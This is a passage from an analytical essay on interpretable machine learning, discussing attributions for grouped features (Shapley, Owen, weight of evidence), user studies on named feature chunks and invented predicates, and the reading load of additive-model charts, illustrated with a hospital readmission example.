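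φ(j) = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins the features in S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before j. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes when the features arrive in random order.

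Suppose a model outputs 1 if features A, B and C are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the features are added one at a time, the output changes only when the last of the three is added, so that feature gets all the credit for that order.

| Order of arrival | Who gets the credit | Do A and B arrive together? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | Yes |
| B, A, C | C | Yes |
| A, C, B | B | No |
| C, A, B | B | Yes |
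| B, C, A | A | No |
| C, B, A | A | Yes |

Each feature gets the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and A and B together have 2/3. If A and B instead form a single player, there are only two orders, with either the pair first or C first, so the pair and C each get 1/2.

The difference comes from the two orders in which C arrives between A and B. In both, a member of the pair arrives last and gets the credit. If A and B are a single player, C can't arrive between them, which removes half of the orders in which the pair gets the credit.

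The Owen value divides the pair's 1/2 between its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it is calculated like the Shapley value, but averages over only the orders in which the members of each group are next to one another. Four orders in the table qualify. C gets the credit in two of them and A and B in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that if every group has one member, all orders qualify and the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

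The three features do the same thing in the model, yet C now has twice the attribution of A. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends an Owen-style attribution when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence, which would be reasonable if A and B were two readings from one blood sample. But if A and B are grouped only for layout, it is hard to justify giving C more credit for being ungrouped.

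The gap can be much larger. Suppose the nurse's patient is 19 points above average because of ten codes that must all be present, nine for heart failure and one for kidney disease. Adding up the individual Shapley values gives heart failure 17.1 points and kidney disease 1.9. Treating the nine heart failure codes as one player gives each condition 9.5.

Jullum and colleagues argue for treating the group as one player, and see no reason to prefer the sum. Their method gives proper Shapley values for the groups and takes far less computation. The formula has 2^(M−1) terms for each of the M features, so going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than ten trillion. The sum does have the advantage of giving C the same 1/3 however anyone groups A and B. With groups as players, a designer who merges two lines can change the number on a third, and a nurse who compares last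 month's layout with this month's could mistake that for a change in the model.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. They note that real data rarely meet these conditions. In simulations with ten features, the gap between the methods for a linear model grew with the correlation between features, but adding products of two features from different groups didn't widen it. A non-linear model with interactions across groups showed a large gap even when the features were independent. This result is puzzling because all the interactions were between two features. When features are independent, the Shapley formula gives each of the two features half of their interaction, and a group that contains one of them gets the same half, so the methods should agree. Their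 estimates relied on random sampling, which may explain the discrepancy. An interaction among three features, as in the example of A, B and C, can produce a real gap.

The same arithmetic applies to how developers encode a feature. One-hot encoding turns a hospital-ward feature with six possible values into six players, and Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping these back into one. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examine the effect of feature representation more broadly for SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values.

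For images, the Owen value also saves computation. With the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, Rashid and colleagues need eight comparisons to score player 1, while the full Shapley formula needs 32. They apply the idea repeatedly through a hierarchy of image regions. The method scores each half of a region by averaging its effect with the other half visible and with the other half masked, then splits the halves and repeats. When the splitting stops, the pixels in each final region share its credit equally. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) likewise extends the Owen value to several layers, from pixels up to meaningful parts of the image.

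Owen values suit a display that readers can expand. If the nurse clicks on "heart failure" to see its nine codes, the codes' Owen values add up to the number shown for heart failure, while their ordinary Shapley values might not.

### Contributions that cancel

Suppose one code in a group contributes +0.4 and the other −0.4. The group's total is zero, the same as for a group that the model ignores. If the model adds the two effects, treating the codes as one player also gives zero, because adding both at once doesn't change the output. Zero is the correct answer to "what if neither code were known?", but it misleads a reader who wants to know whether one of the codes matters.

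An explanation that shows only the largest totals will omit such a group, so the reader can't ask about it. Designers could prevent this by printing the positive and negative parts separately, as "+0.4 and −0.4". That takes little space and would also have shown the two negative codes behind the nurse's "heart failure 8".

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that groups may hide single features of interest, but think the benefits are far greater when there are many features. Their car-insurance example suggests how easily a group can hide a feature. They explain four drivers' predicted chances of making a claim with three groups: personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four, personal information raises the prediction, which they attribute partly to her 27-mile drive to work. Another woman drives 42 miles, yet her personal information lowers the prediction.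 If distance works the same way for her, something else in the group more than cancels it, perhaps that she has no children at home, but the chart shows only one bar for the whole group.

Developers can also use a group to hide a feature's effect on purpose. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. A developer could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", where its effect would no longer be visible. The lines would still add up to the model's output, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem.

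### Weight of evidence

Game theory isn't the only source of attributions for groups. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly some evidence e supports a hypothesis h:

woe(h : e) = log ( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) )

P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the fever's weight in favour of flu is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A negative weight means that the evidence counts against the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, evidence adds its weight to the logarithm of the odds. If the starting probability for the hospital's patients is 12 percent, the evidence that raises it to 31 percent for the nurse's patient has a total weight of about 1.19.

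To break that total down, the method uses the chain rule of probability. For three groups of features it gives

woe(h : e₁, e₂, e₃) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁) + woe(h : e₃ | e₁, e₂)

The second term is the weight of the second group given the first, and the third term is the weight of the third group given the first two. The terms add up exactly to the total for any grouping, but the size of each term can depend on the order of the groups.

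For example, a code for home oxygen might appear in 40 percent of the patients the model predicts will return and 10 percent of the others, which gives it a weight of log 4, or 1.39. Suppose it always appears together with a code for oxygen equipment, and neither appears alone. Whichever code comes first gets 1.39, and the other gets zero because it adds no information. If both are in one group, the group gets 1.39 and their order doesn't matter. Grouping features that carry the same information therefore removes the arbitrary choice of which comes first, although the order of the groups can still affect their weights. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using known independence between groups to choose the order, or ordering them at random or by weight.

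In practice, the conditional probabilities can be hard to estimate. Naive Bayes, a common shortcut, assumes that features are independent within each class, so it would count the oxygen codes twice, for a total of 2.77. The order would no longer matter, but only because the method ignores the overlap.

Weights within a group can cancel out, as Shapley values can. When there are many groups, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the most important, such as those with a weight above 2 or below −2. This filter would leave out a group whose strong members offset each other.

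The method in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) takes feature groups as an input and accepts any division of the features. For their user study, the researchers made the groups by hand. The model sorted news articles into six categories such as "business" and "lifestyle", and one group, "length", combined features such as the number of words in the title and in the article, and the average word length. According to the notebook reprinted in the paper's longer version, this was a "simple and natural grouping". But the "length" group also included the article's share of unique words, which a reader might have looked for under style.

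### Where to draw the groups

Jullum and colleagues propose grouping features either by similar practical meaning or origin, such as everything about a house's location, or by statistical dependence, using a clustering algorithm to put correlated features together. *Shapley Sets* (2023) instead looks for groups of features that interact in the model, so that the model's output breaks down into separate contributions from the groups.

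These criteria can place the same code in different groups. Heart failure belongs with heart valve disease by meaning, but it might correlate most strongly with home oxygen in this hospital's records. The hospital's model might instead combine it with kidney disease, as in the earlier example where kidney disease adds 5 points alone but 12 in a patient with heart failure.

Each choice is useful for something different. A "heart" line is the easiest to recognise, but the extra 7 points from the combination of heart and kidney disease then have to go partly to each of two lines. (Experts often have ready-made systems for grouping by meaning, including the official classifications of medical codes.)

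Grouping correlated features keeps one underlying fact from appearing as many small attributions. With Jullum and colleagues' definition of v(S), correlated features share credit, so ten related codes might each get 1 point and seem unimportant. Grouping them also makes it easier to guess the codes from the group's name. But the correlation is in the patient data, and the model could still raise its prediction for one code and lower it for a correlated one. Those effects are especially likely to cancel in the group's total, since most patients who have one code also have the other.

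Grouping features by their interactions in the model comes closest to producing units that the model depends on as a whole. The line "heart and kidney disease together" could show the full effect of the combination. Cardiologists call linked heart and kidney trouble cardiorenal syndrome, but there's no reason to expect most combinations that a model uses to have familiar names. If the model combined heart failure with the day of discharge, the group would be faithful to the model but still look like an error. Groups can also become too large. When A interacts with B and B with C, all three have to go together, so in a model where nearly all features interact at least slightly, a strict version of the rule would put every feature in one group.

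Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping features and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. This seems good advice for an auditor, because a number that changes a lot between groupings is a sign that features in different groups interact or correlate. A nurse with a few minutes per patient is unlikely to compare three versions. Grouping features by meaning is probably the best default for her, provided that the display marks large interactions between groups and lets her open each group to see its features.

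### Grouped and single features in user studies

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues let ten machine learning practitioners view the weight of evidence by feature or by group while answering questions about the news-article model, such as which aspects of an article had contributed most to the prediction. The model had 59 features according to the paper and 53 according to the notebook.

The participants had no overwhelming preference, and all of them switched between the two views. One said that groups made the plot "easier to manage", while another wanted to know exactly which feature was responsible. People with more machine learning experience tended to use single features, and those who worked with customers more often based their answers on groups. The researchers rightly call these differences inconclusive, since there were only ten participants. Some experienced participants also distrusted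 the groups because they assumed that software had formed them.

This study is better evidence of what people want than of how well they perform. Everyone had access to both views, so it can't show whether people who saw only feature groups would make more mistakes. The participants also built models for a living, and nurses or patients might ask to switch views less often.

In a 2026 study by Rashid and colleagues, 20 people ranked four explanation maps for each of four images by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction. Participants put the map based on the new colour-and-shape hierarchy first in 51 percent of cases. A map from Grad-CAM, which highlights areas using the network's internal signals, came first in 33 percent, LIME's superpixels in 10 percent and a hierarchy of rectangles in 6 percent. Both hierarchies use the Owen formula, so the preference between them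 suggests that people care where the boundaries fall. But all four maps highlight areas, and the participants didn't have to predict what the model would do.

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares text explanations that use features selected for informativeness alone with ones that use features selected for a balance of informativeness and understandability. Participants rate both kinds and choose the more understandable explanation in each pair. This tests which features to show, not whether to combine them, and an explanation can be pleasant to read without helping anyone predict the model's output. An experiment to isolate the effect of grouping would have to keep the model, features and attribution method the same, show some people nine codes and others one line, and give everyone the same simulation task.

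## Whether naming a group of features helps the reader

No experiment has tested whether naming a group of features helps readers of attributions, but the alien experiments come close to testing this for explanations made of rules. To the researchers' surprise, people were slower when the rules used a name for a recurring group of features than when the rules listed the features each time. Whether a nurse would also do better without the phrase "heart failure" depends on why the names slowed people down.

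### The same rules written twice

The rules in a decision set are independent, so the reader can look for one whose condition fits the case and take its output. In a rule list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so the reader has to keep track of the order. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described the behaviour of decision sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists. A decision set can be the model itself, in which case the explanation has perfect fidelity, or it can mimic a neural network on cases close to a particular patient.

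Suppose the hospital has a second model that recommends follow-up after discharge, and three of the codes grouped as "transition burden" appear together in two of that model's rules.

| Clause spelled out | Clause named |
|---|---|
| | Transition burden = wound care or home oxygen or missed dialysis |
| If (wound care or home oxygen or missed dialysis) and over 75: home visit | If transition burden and over 75: home visit |
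| If (wound care or home oxygen or missed dialysis) and lives alone: phone call | If transition burden and lives alone: phone call |
| If new to insulin: diabetes clinic | If new to insulin: diabetes clinic |

For an 80-year-old who lives with his daughter and has home oxygen, the nurse using the left-hand version finds "home oxygen" in the first rule, sees that he is over 75, and has her answer. With the right-hand version, she finds "home oxygen" in the definition, concludes that he has "transition burden", and then looks for that phrase in the rules.

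Both versions give the same output for every patient, so the name does not reduce fidelity. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of methods for learning rules as logic programs, similarly treats two programs with different vocabularies as equivalent if they have the same consequences for the relation being learned. A named clause therefore only moves information, as long as its definition is on the page, whereas the line "heart failure 8" discards nine separate attributions.

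### The alien experiments

Lage and colleagues reasoned that naming a group of features makes the rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to process. They predicted that the first effect would be larger and that people would answer faster with named chunks.

The researchers tested this on imaginary aliens in two domains. In the recipe domain, participants read that a machine learning system had learned what food each alien likes in settings such as "weekend" or "laughing". In the clinical domain, it had learned which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. The researchers chose these domains because a mistake would be merely unpleasant in the first but could be fatal in the second. They invented drug names that start with the same letter as the class of drug, so the antibiotics were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin. Every question was about a different alien, to discourage participants from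 carrying over what they had learned from the last one.

Lage and colleagues gave every rule set four rules containing one, three or five chunks, either named or spelled out. Each named chunk added one line. Participants answered eighteen questions, one for each task (verification, simulation and counterfactual) in each of these six combinations. Each question came with three observations about the alien, two of which mattered only through the chunks. Participants had to use every chunk to answer, and each name appeared twice in the rules.

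The researchers recruited 150 people per domain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed only those who answered a full set of three practice questions correctly within two attempts, and they dropped a few people who spent more than five minutes on one question. That left 55 people in the clinical domain and 62 in the recipe domain. Lage and colleagues write that the tasks were probably hard for laypeople because they had designed them for expert users.

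In their 2018 study, Narayanan and colleagues tested only verification. They recruited 100 people per domain, asked each person ten questions, and used every number of chunks from one to five. The table gives the main estimates from both studies.

| Times in seconds | 2018, clinical | 2018, recipe | 2019, clinical | 2019, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 73 | 77 | 55 | 62 |
| Added by each further chunk | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
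| Saved by leaving chunks unnamed | 11.8 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| Added by each further line of rules (separate experiment) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Cost of three further lines | 9.9 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

In the 2019 study, each extra chunk added about six seconds, averaged over named and unnamed chunks, so five chunks took about 24 seconds longer than one. Participants were 13.0 seconds faster in one domain and 7.9 seconds faster in the other when the chunks were unnamed. These differences are large because the average session lasted 19 minutes, including the tutorial, which leaves little more than a minute for each of the eighteen questions.

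The clinical and recipe columns in the 2019 results table may be swapped. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines had a significant effect only in the recipe domain, but the stronger effect in the table is under "clinical". Several other statements in the text also match the table only if the labels are swapped. Swapping them wouldn't change the direction of any result here, because both domains favoured unnamed chunks.

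Participants also rated the unnamed version easier, by 0.23 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale, though only the larger difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers warn that ratings on Mechanical Turk may simply reflect speed, because people who finish sooner earn more per hour.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between named and unnamed chunks. In the 2019 study, the regression weights imply that the odds of a correct answer were 22 and 16 percent lower without names. Response times covered only correct answers, so people may have read the unnamed version faster but less carefully. However, the 2018 estimates, which were just as uncertain, slightly favored unnamed chunks. The 2018 study also found some signs that accuracy rose with the number of chunks, and Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether new concepts force people to concentrate.

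Lage and colleagues used few rule sets, a weakness that neither the number of participants nor the second domain can fix. They wrote one by hand for each combination of conditions, reused it for all three tasks with the terms shuffled, and used the same logical structures in both domains. The 2019 comparison of named and unnamed chunks therefore rests on three pairs of rule sets, and the second domain repeats the finding with new people and new words but the same logic. If one of the named versions happened to be awkward, every participant would have encountered the same problem.

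### Why the names slowed people down

The simplest explanation, that the named versions were longer, seems to account for only about a third of the time that people saved without names. Versions with one, three or five names had three more lines on average. In a separate 2019 experiment on the size of rule sets, each further line added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, so three lines would add 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. Neither paper makes this calculation, and it is rough because it applies the time per line from one group of people to another.

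The result is very different with the 2018 figures. Each line added more than three seconds in that study, so three lines would account for 74 to 84 percent of the gap. Narayanan and colleagues considered the same explanation and thought the effect of naming looked larger than that of the added lines, but by their own numbers the difference is small.

The 2019 size experiment's estimate of 3.0 to 3.5 seconds for a further line is probably too low for the lines that define chunks. In that experiment, each observation about the alien appeared three times no matter how many lines the rule set had, so people could skip much of the added text in a longer set. They couldn't skip the definitions in the chunk experiment, because they needed every chunk for the answer.

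Naming a group also makes the rules harder to scan. When a rule spells out the clause, its words match those in the observation, and the reader can find "coughing" by eye. Once "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing", the reader has to translate "coughing" into "windy" before searching. While designing the size experiment, Lage and colleagues had noticed that people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant terms but had to read the outputs in full. The chunks were groups of conditions, so naming them shortened a part of the rules that people could already use quickly.

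This shortcut works best for an "or", where the reader can stop at the first match. For "wound care and home oxygen and missed dialysis", she has to check all three terms, and a name might save more work if she needs the result again. However, in the pilot studies in their technical report, Lage and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between "and" and "or", so the type of clause may matter less than this reasoning suggests.

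Some of the definitions may also have depended on others. Narayanan and colleagues describe the named version as several simple lines, "each defining a new concept for the next line". In the 2019 study, only two observations were relevant to the chunks, and each appeared in a single definition. With five chunks, at least three must have depended on other chunks or been false for the alien. The reader of such a chain has to remember intermediate results, which the spelled-out version avoids by putting everything on one long line.

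Lage and colleagues offer two guesses that fit this account. The definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or people may prefer resolving one long line to resolving two short ones. In their technical report, they propose highlighting the places where the observed terms appear. Highlighting should remove most of the difficulty a name adds if the problem is searching, but it should help much less if the problem is remembering intermediate results.

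A hospital's computer already stores each patient's codes, so it can print "transition burden: yes (home oxygen)" next to the rules, an option the aliens' rule sets lacked. The nurse would then skip the definition and go straight to the rule. She would also see which code made the answer "yes", so she wouldn't need to look it up when someone asks.

### When a name makes the text shorter

The names in the alien experiments could save little space, if any. Counting the words shows why, although the papers don't include this calculation.

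Suppose a clause has L terms and the rules use it k times. Spelled out, it takes up kL terms. If it has a name, the definition takes L + 1 terms (the clause and its name) and each use takes one more, for a total of L + 1 + k. The named version is shorter only if

kL > L + 1 + k, or equivalently k(L − 1) > L + 1

Naming a clause that is used only once never saves space. If the clause is used twice, a name saves space only when the clause has more than three terms, and if it is used three times, more than two. If it is used four or more times, two terms are enough. The hospital's three-code clause appears twice, so it takes six terms with or without a name.

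"Windy" stands for only two terms, so using it twice in the rules takes four terms spelled out and five with the name, counting the definition. Lage and colleagues used each name twice, so a name saved space only if it replaced a clause of four or more terms. The full definition of "transition burden" has eleven codes. Two uses take 22 terms spelled out and 14 with the name, and ten uses take 110 spelled out and 22 with the name.

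Space only approximates effort, because readers don't spend equal time on every term. A reader who recognises her term early in a long "or" can ignore the rest. The formula also leaves out familiarity. Readers may not need a printed definition of "heart failure" for a quick reading, in which case naming it saves space at the first use. A nurse would still need the definition to answer an exact simulation question.

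People in the alien experiments also had no time to learn the definitions. Each alien had its own rules, so a definition was useful for one question at most, and nobody could have turned "windy" into a memory chunk. Lage and colleagues recognised this limitation and asked for follow-up studies with more familiar concepts and with names that the rules use more often.

### Invented predicates in logic programs

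Researchers had earlier asked much the same question about logic programs. In inductive logic programming, a computer learns rules about relations, called predicates, from examples and background knowledge. A system that already has the predicates "father" and "mother" can define "grandparent" with four rules, one for each combination of the two. It can instead define a new predicate that is true of any father or mother, and then define a grandparent as a parent of a parent. Creating a new predicate in this way is called predicate invention. The computer has no English word for the new predicate, so it uses an arbitrary symbol, such as p1.

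*Inductive logic programming at 30* explains that predicate invention can make programs smaller, which helps the computer because most systems struggle to learn large ones. In April 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues used four family relations to test whether the smaller programs are also easier for people to understand, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*

They measure a program's size by counting every appearance of a predicate or variable. Applying that count to their programs gives the following sizes.

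| Relation to define | Rules without p1 | Rules with p1 | Size without p1 | Size with p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 30 | 27 |

Naming "parent" shortens the definition of great-grandparent far more than the break-even formula would predict. The rules in these programs contain no "or", so without the name, each use of "parent" doubles the number of rules, and three uses require eight. The alien rules could contain "or" inside a condition, so each use adds only one more copy of the clause. A name therefore saves more in a rule language that lacks "or".

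The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the language the rules were written in. The researchers analysed the answers of 78 of the 87 students who began. Each student received two of the four programs with p1 and two without it. For each program they answered seven questions, such as whether the relation holds between two named people, for a score from 0 to 7.

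The researchers also showed some students the predicates "father" and "mother", and others the meaningless names q1 and q2. Some students had to think of a name for the relation before answering the questions, and others only afterwards.

Adding p1 had no general effect on the scores. It came closest to helping with great-grandparent, where it saved the most text, but only for students who had meaningless names and hadn't yet tried to name the relation. They scored 1.59 points higher with p1 (p = 0.09). If the researchers split the students evenly, this compares about ten people with p1 to ten without. Schmid and colleagues count the result as partial confirmation that an invented predicate helps when it makes a program shorter. That seems generous, because the difference appeared in only one of several combinations of conditions and wasn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

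Cutting a program to a quarter of its size should be close to the best case for naming, yet the benefit to students was too small or too variable for a study of this size to establish. In the alien experiments, the names probably saved no space and clearly slowed participants down. The two results don't conflict, because the students' scores don't measure speed, and p1 might have made students slower or faster without changing their scores.

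### Meaningful and meaningless names

Familiar words for father and mother seemed to help. Students who saw them had higher average scores on all four programs. The difference was significant only for grandfather (1.55 points), where it also depended on whether the program contained p1. For great-grandparent, the difference was 1.12 points (p = 0.069).

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a longer account of the experiment, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain that the meaningless version also replaced the names of the family members with two-letter strings. Students with the meaningful version could therefore use what they knew about families, such as the fact that nobody is their own grandfather. The benefit may have come more from recognising a family tree than from the words in the rules.

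The study also didn't compare a meaningful name for the group with a meaningless one. The predicate for "parent" was called p1 in every condition, even when its definition contained "father" and "mother". Lage and colleagues cite the study as finding that "human-recognizable intermediate predicates" can sometimes improve simulation time. But students could recognise p1 as "parent" only from its definition, and the result for p1 concerned the number of correct answers rather than simulation time.

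Students who came up with a correct name for the relation did much better than those who gave a wrong one.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Telling students to think of a name first did not generally improve their scores, a result that *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) also notes in its review of the experiment. It is more likely that students who understood the program could both name the relation and answer the questions than that finding a name helped them understand. Muggleton and colleagues accept that solving the tasks well may help people recognise the relation, the reverse of the original interpretation.

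People sometimes name things without being told to. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes on their papers, and some wrote down names for p and p1 before answering, presumably because they found this useful. But 13 of the 16 answered everything correctly, so the pilot could show little benefit from names, whoever supplied them. A reader who writes "parent" next to p1 has also had to work out what p1 means, unlike a reader who is given the name.

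The ability to name a group may be more useful for testing an explanation than for helping the reader understand it. If nurses who see the eleven codes can't agree on what to call them, "transition burden" probably isn't a concept they already have. Schmid and colleagues similarly suggest that when someone takes a long time to name a predicate, the system could show examples of how the predicate behaves. For the nurse, these could be past patients with and without transition burden.

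### When the rules themselves help or harm

A second experiment in the 2018 paper tested something different from the first. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. After seeing the rules that a learning system called Metagol had produced, they averaged 5.24. The second group, which had the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

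This is good evidence that people can use rules they couldn't have discovered. It doesn't show whether an invented predicate would have helped, since everyone eventually received the same rules. Metagol's output apparently had no such predicate. The paper mentions four rules, and "grandparent" takes four when the parent clause is spelled out but three with p1. So students did fairly well with spelled-out rules full of unfamiliar terms.

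Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) studies people learning simple games and counts an explanation as harmful if their performance falls. It proposes that harm occurs when a learned theory is complex and demanding to carry out. By that account, shortening a theory with invented predicates could still make it harmful if each new name adds a step the player must work through.

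The alien experiments couldn't have detected harm of this kind. Their participants knew nothing about the aliens beyond the rules they were given, so without the explanation they could only have guessed. A nurse already has her own estimate of a patient's risk, and an unfamiliar term could confuse her and make that estimate worse. To detect this, a study would need a group that gets no explanation.

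### Testing a name the reader already knows

In all these experiments, the groups had unfamiliar names or no names. None of the experiments replaced a group's members with the word readers normally use for the group. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* pointed out in 2018 that no existing system could learn deeply structured theories for realistic problems, which helps explain why researchers tested people on small family trees.

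The outputs in the aliens' rules did have familiar names. An alien wanted "grains", and a dictionary on the screen listed bagels, rice and pasta as grains. Since the rules used "grains" in every condition, the experiments can't show whether the word helped. A follow-up could replace it with "bagels, rice or pasta" in half the questions. Lage and colleagues found that people had to read the whole clause on the output side. This makes scanning harder there, so a short name could help more.

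Using both domains would make this a better test than using either alone. People know from the recipe domain that rice is a grain, but in the clinical domain they have to look up whether Adenon is an antibiotic, even though they know the word "antibiotics". If the label "grains" speeds people up and "antibiotics" doesn't, the benefit comes from knowing what belongs to the group, and there would be little reason to use a label such as "transition burden" that only sounds familiar.

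A version for nurses could compare the name "heart failure" with a list of its nine codes and with an invented name for the same codes. It should include patients for whom the hospital's definition differs from ordinary clinical use, such as someone whose heart-failure diagnosis the billing department has filed outside those nine codes. Nurses would probably answer fastest with "heart failure" but make the most mistakes on those patients, because they would have little reason to check a definition they thought they knew.

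## How many units a reader can use and how they combine

Designers often cap the number of units in an explanation, as the hospital did when it gave the nurse five lines instead of forty codes. A cap counts all units equally, even though some demand more of the reader than others. The hospital could fill its five places with five weights, such as "2 points for each admission in the past year", with five curves that each show how the score changes with one feature, such as age, or with the records of five past patients. A weight is one number, a curve for age gives a value for every possible age, and a record may run to several screens.

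How the units combine matters too. The nurse can see at a glance which of five weights is the largest, but adding them up takes her longer. If a rule flags patients who have exactly one of two conditions, she has to check both conditions for every patient.

### Counting the pieces of a curve

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, proposed a common measure of effort for weights and curves. They worked with generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each feature and add the contributions together:

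g(E(Y)) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

E(Y) is the expected outcome, f₀ is a starting value, and f₁ to f_d are the functions for the d features. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which the contributions add. A model of house prices can leave the price as it is, while a model of probabilities usually works with the logarithm of the odds. Each feature's function can be any curve, which a designer can draw as a line graph. In a linear model every function is a straight line, so one weight describes it. A sparse linear model keeps only a few features.

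Abdul and colleagues measure how demanding a curve is by counting its visual chunks, the pieces into which its turning points divide it. A curve that falls, rises and falls again has two turning points, so it has three visual chunks. They based this on research on graph reading, which found that people take longer to read a line that changes trend more often, especially if it reverses direction.

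This count leaves out changes in slope that don't reverse the curve's direction. If the hospital's curve for age is flat until 75 and then climbs steeply, it has one visual chunk, the same as a gentle slope, even though the nurse needs to remember the change at 75. A dip of a tenth of a point in the flat part would add a second chunk, although she could safely ignore the dip.

The load of a whole chart is then a weighted sum:

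load ∝ N + αL + βB

N is the total number of visual chunks in the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of bars (strictly "lollipops", each a dot whose position shows a feature's weight). The constants α and β are the efforts of reading a straight-line graph and a bar, respectively, relative to reading one piece of a curve.

Abdul and colleagues used this measure to look for models that were both accurate and easy to read. Their method drops the features that are least informative about the outcome, turns the straightest of the remaining curves into bars, and smooths the rest. The result is a chart with a few curves and a few bars.

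### What the reading times showed

To estimate α and β, the researchers made 27 charts with four, eight or twelve features. The share of features drawn as curves ranged from none to all, and the rest were straight-line graphs or bars. Each participant, recruited through Mechanical Turk, studied one chart for as long as they liked, knowing it would disappear before the questions. Of the 1,318 people who started, 305 passed the screening, which included a test of graph reading.

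The researchers fitted a regression to the logarithm of reading time, controlling for each person's age and how accurately they recalled the chart. The regression had an R² of 0.34, so it left about two thirds of the variation in log reading time unexplained.

| Element of the chart | Weight in the regression | Relative to one piece of a curve |
|---|---|---|
| One visual chunk of a curve | 0.039 | 1 |
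| One straight-line graph | 0.071 | 1.8 |
| One bar | 0.048 | 1.2 |

The last column follows from the weights, but the paper gives 0.686 instead of 1.2 for the bar. Because 0.686 is close to 0.048 divided by 0.071, the researchers seem to have mistakenly compared the bar with a straight-line graph. Their conclusion that bars are quicker to read than straight-line graphs still holds, but the error matters when comparing charts with different mixtures of bars and curves. For example, one chart might have twelve bars, and another might have four bars and three curves with ten pieces in total. With the paper's constant, their loads are 8.2 and 12.7, so the all-bar chart looks much easier. With the corrected constant, the loads are nearly equal, at 14.8 and 14.9.

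A bigger problem is that the data don't show that turning points slow people down. The original regression has separate weights for the number of curves (0.385) and the number of visual chunks (−0.073). The negative weight means that, for a given number of curves, people spent less time on charts with more turning points. Abdul and colleagues got the figure of 0.039 by merging the two weights, which they justify by noting that the number of visual chunks per curve hardly varied in their charts, staying at about 3.4. But with so little variation, the experiment was poorly suited to separating the effect of another turn from that of another curve. They suggest that people process several visual chunks of a curve in one batch, in which case the curve might be a better unit to count.

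On these figures, an average curve weighs about 0.13, nearly as much as three bars, so five curves would be about as demanding as fourteen bars. This conversion is rough, but it's better than counting a curve and a bar as equal.

The regression predicts the logarithm of reading time, so each additional bar lengthens the time by a fixed percentage, about 5 percent if the logarithm is natural. The alien experiments with named clauses instead estimated a fixed number of seconds for each additional chunk. Neither study was designed to test which pattern is right, and the two could predict very different times for a chart with forty units.

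### Quick to read and hard to use

In the main study, Abdul and colleagues compared three charts that explained predictions of Boston house prices from up to twelve features: a sparse linear model with bars, a full additive model with curves, and a hybrid. The group sizes add up to 381 people, although the paper gives a total of 398.

| Task | Was the chart in view? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and memorising the chart | Yes | Sparse and hybrid about equally fast, full model slower |
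| Redrawing the relationships | No | Sparse and hybrid about equally accurate, full model worse |
| Matching unlabelled graphs or bars to features | No | No significant difference |
| Answering what-if questions | Yes | Full model best, then hybrid, then sparse |

For the what-if questions, participants had to work out how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. A curve contains more visual chunks than a bar, but participants could get the answer by reading off two heights and subtracting. With a bar, they had to multiply the weight by the size of the change, and one participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

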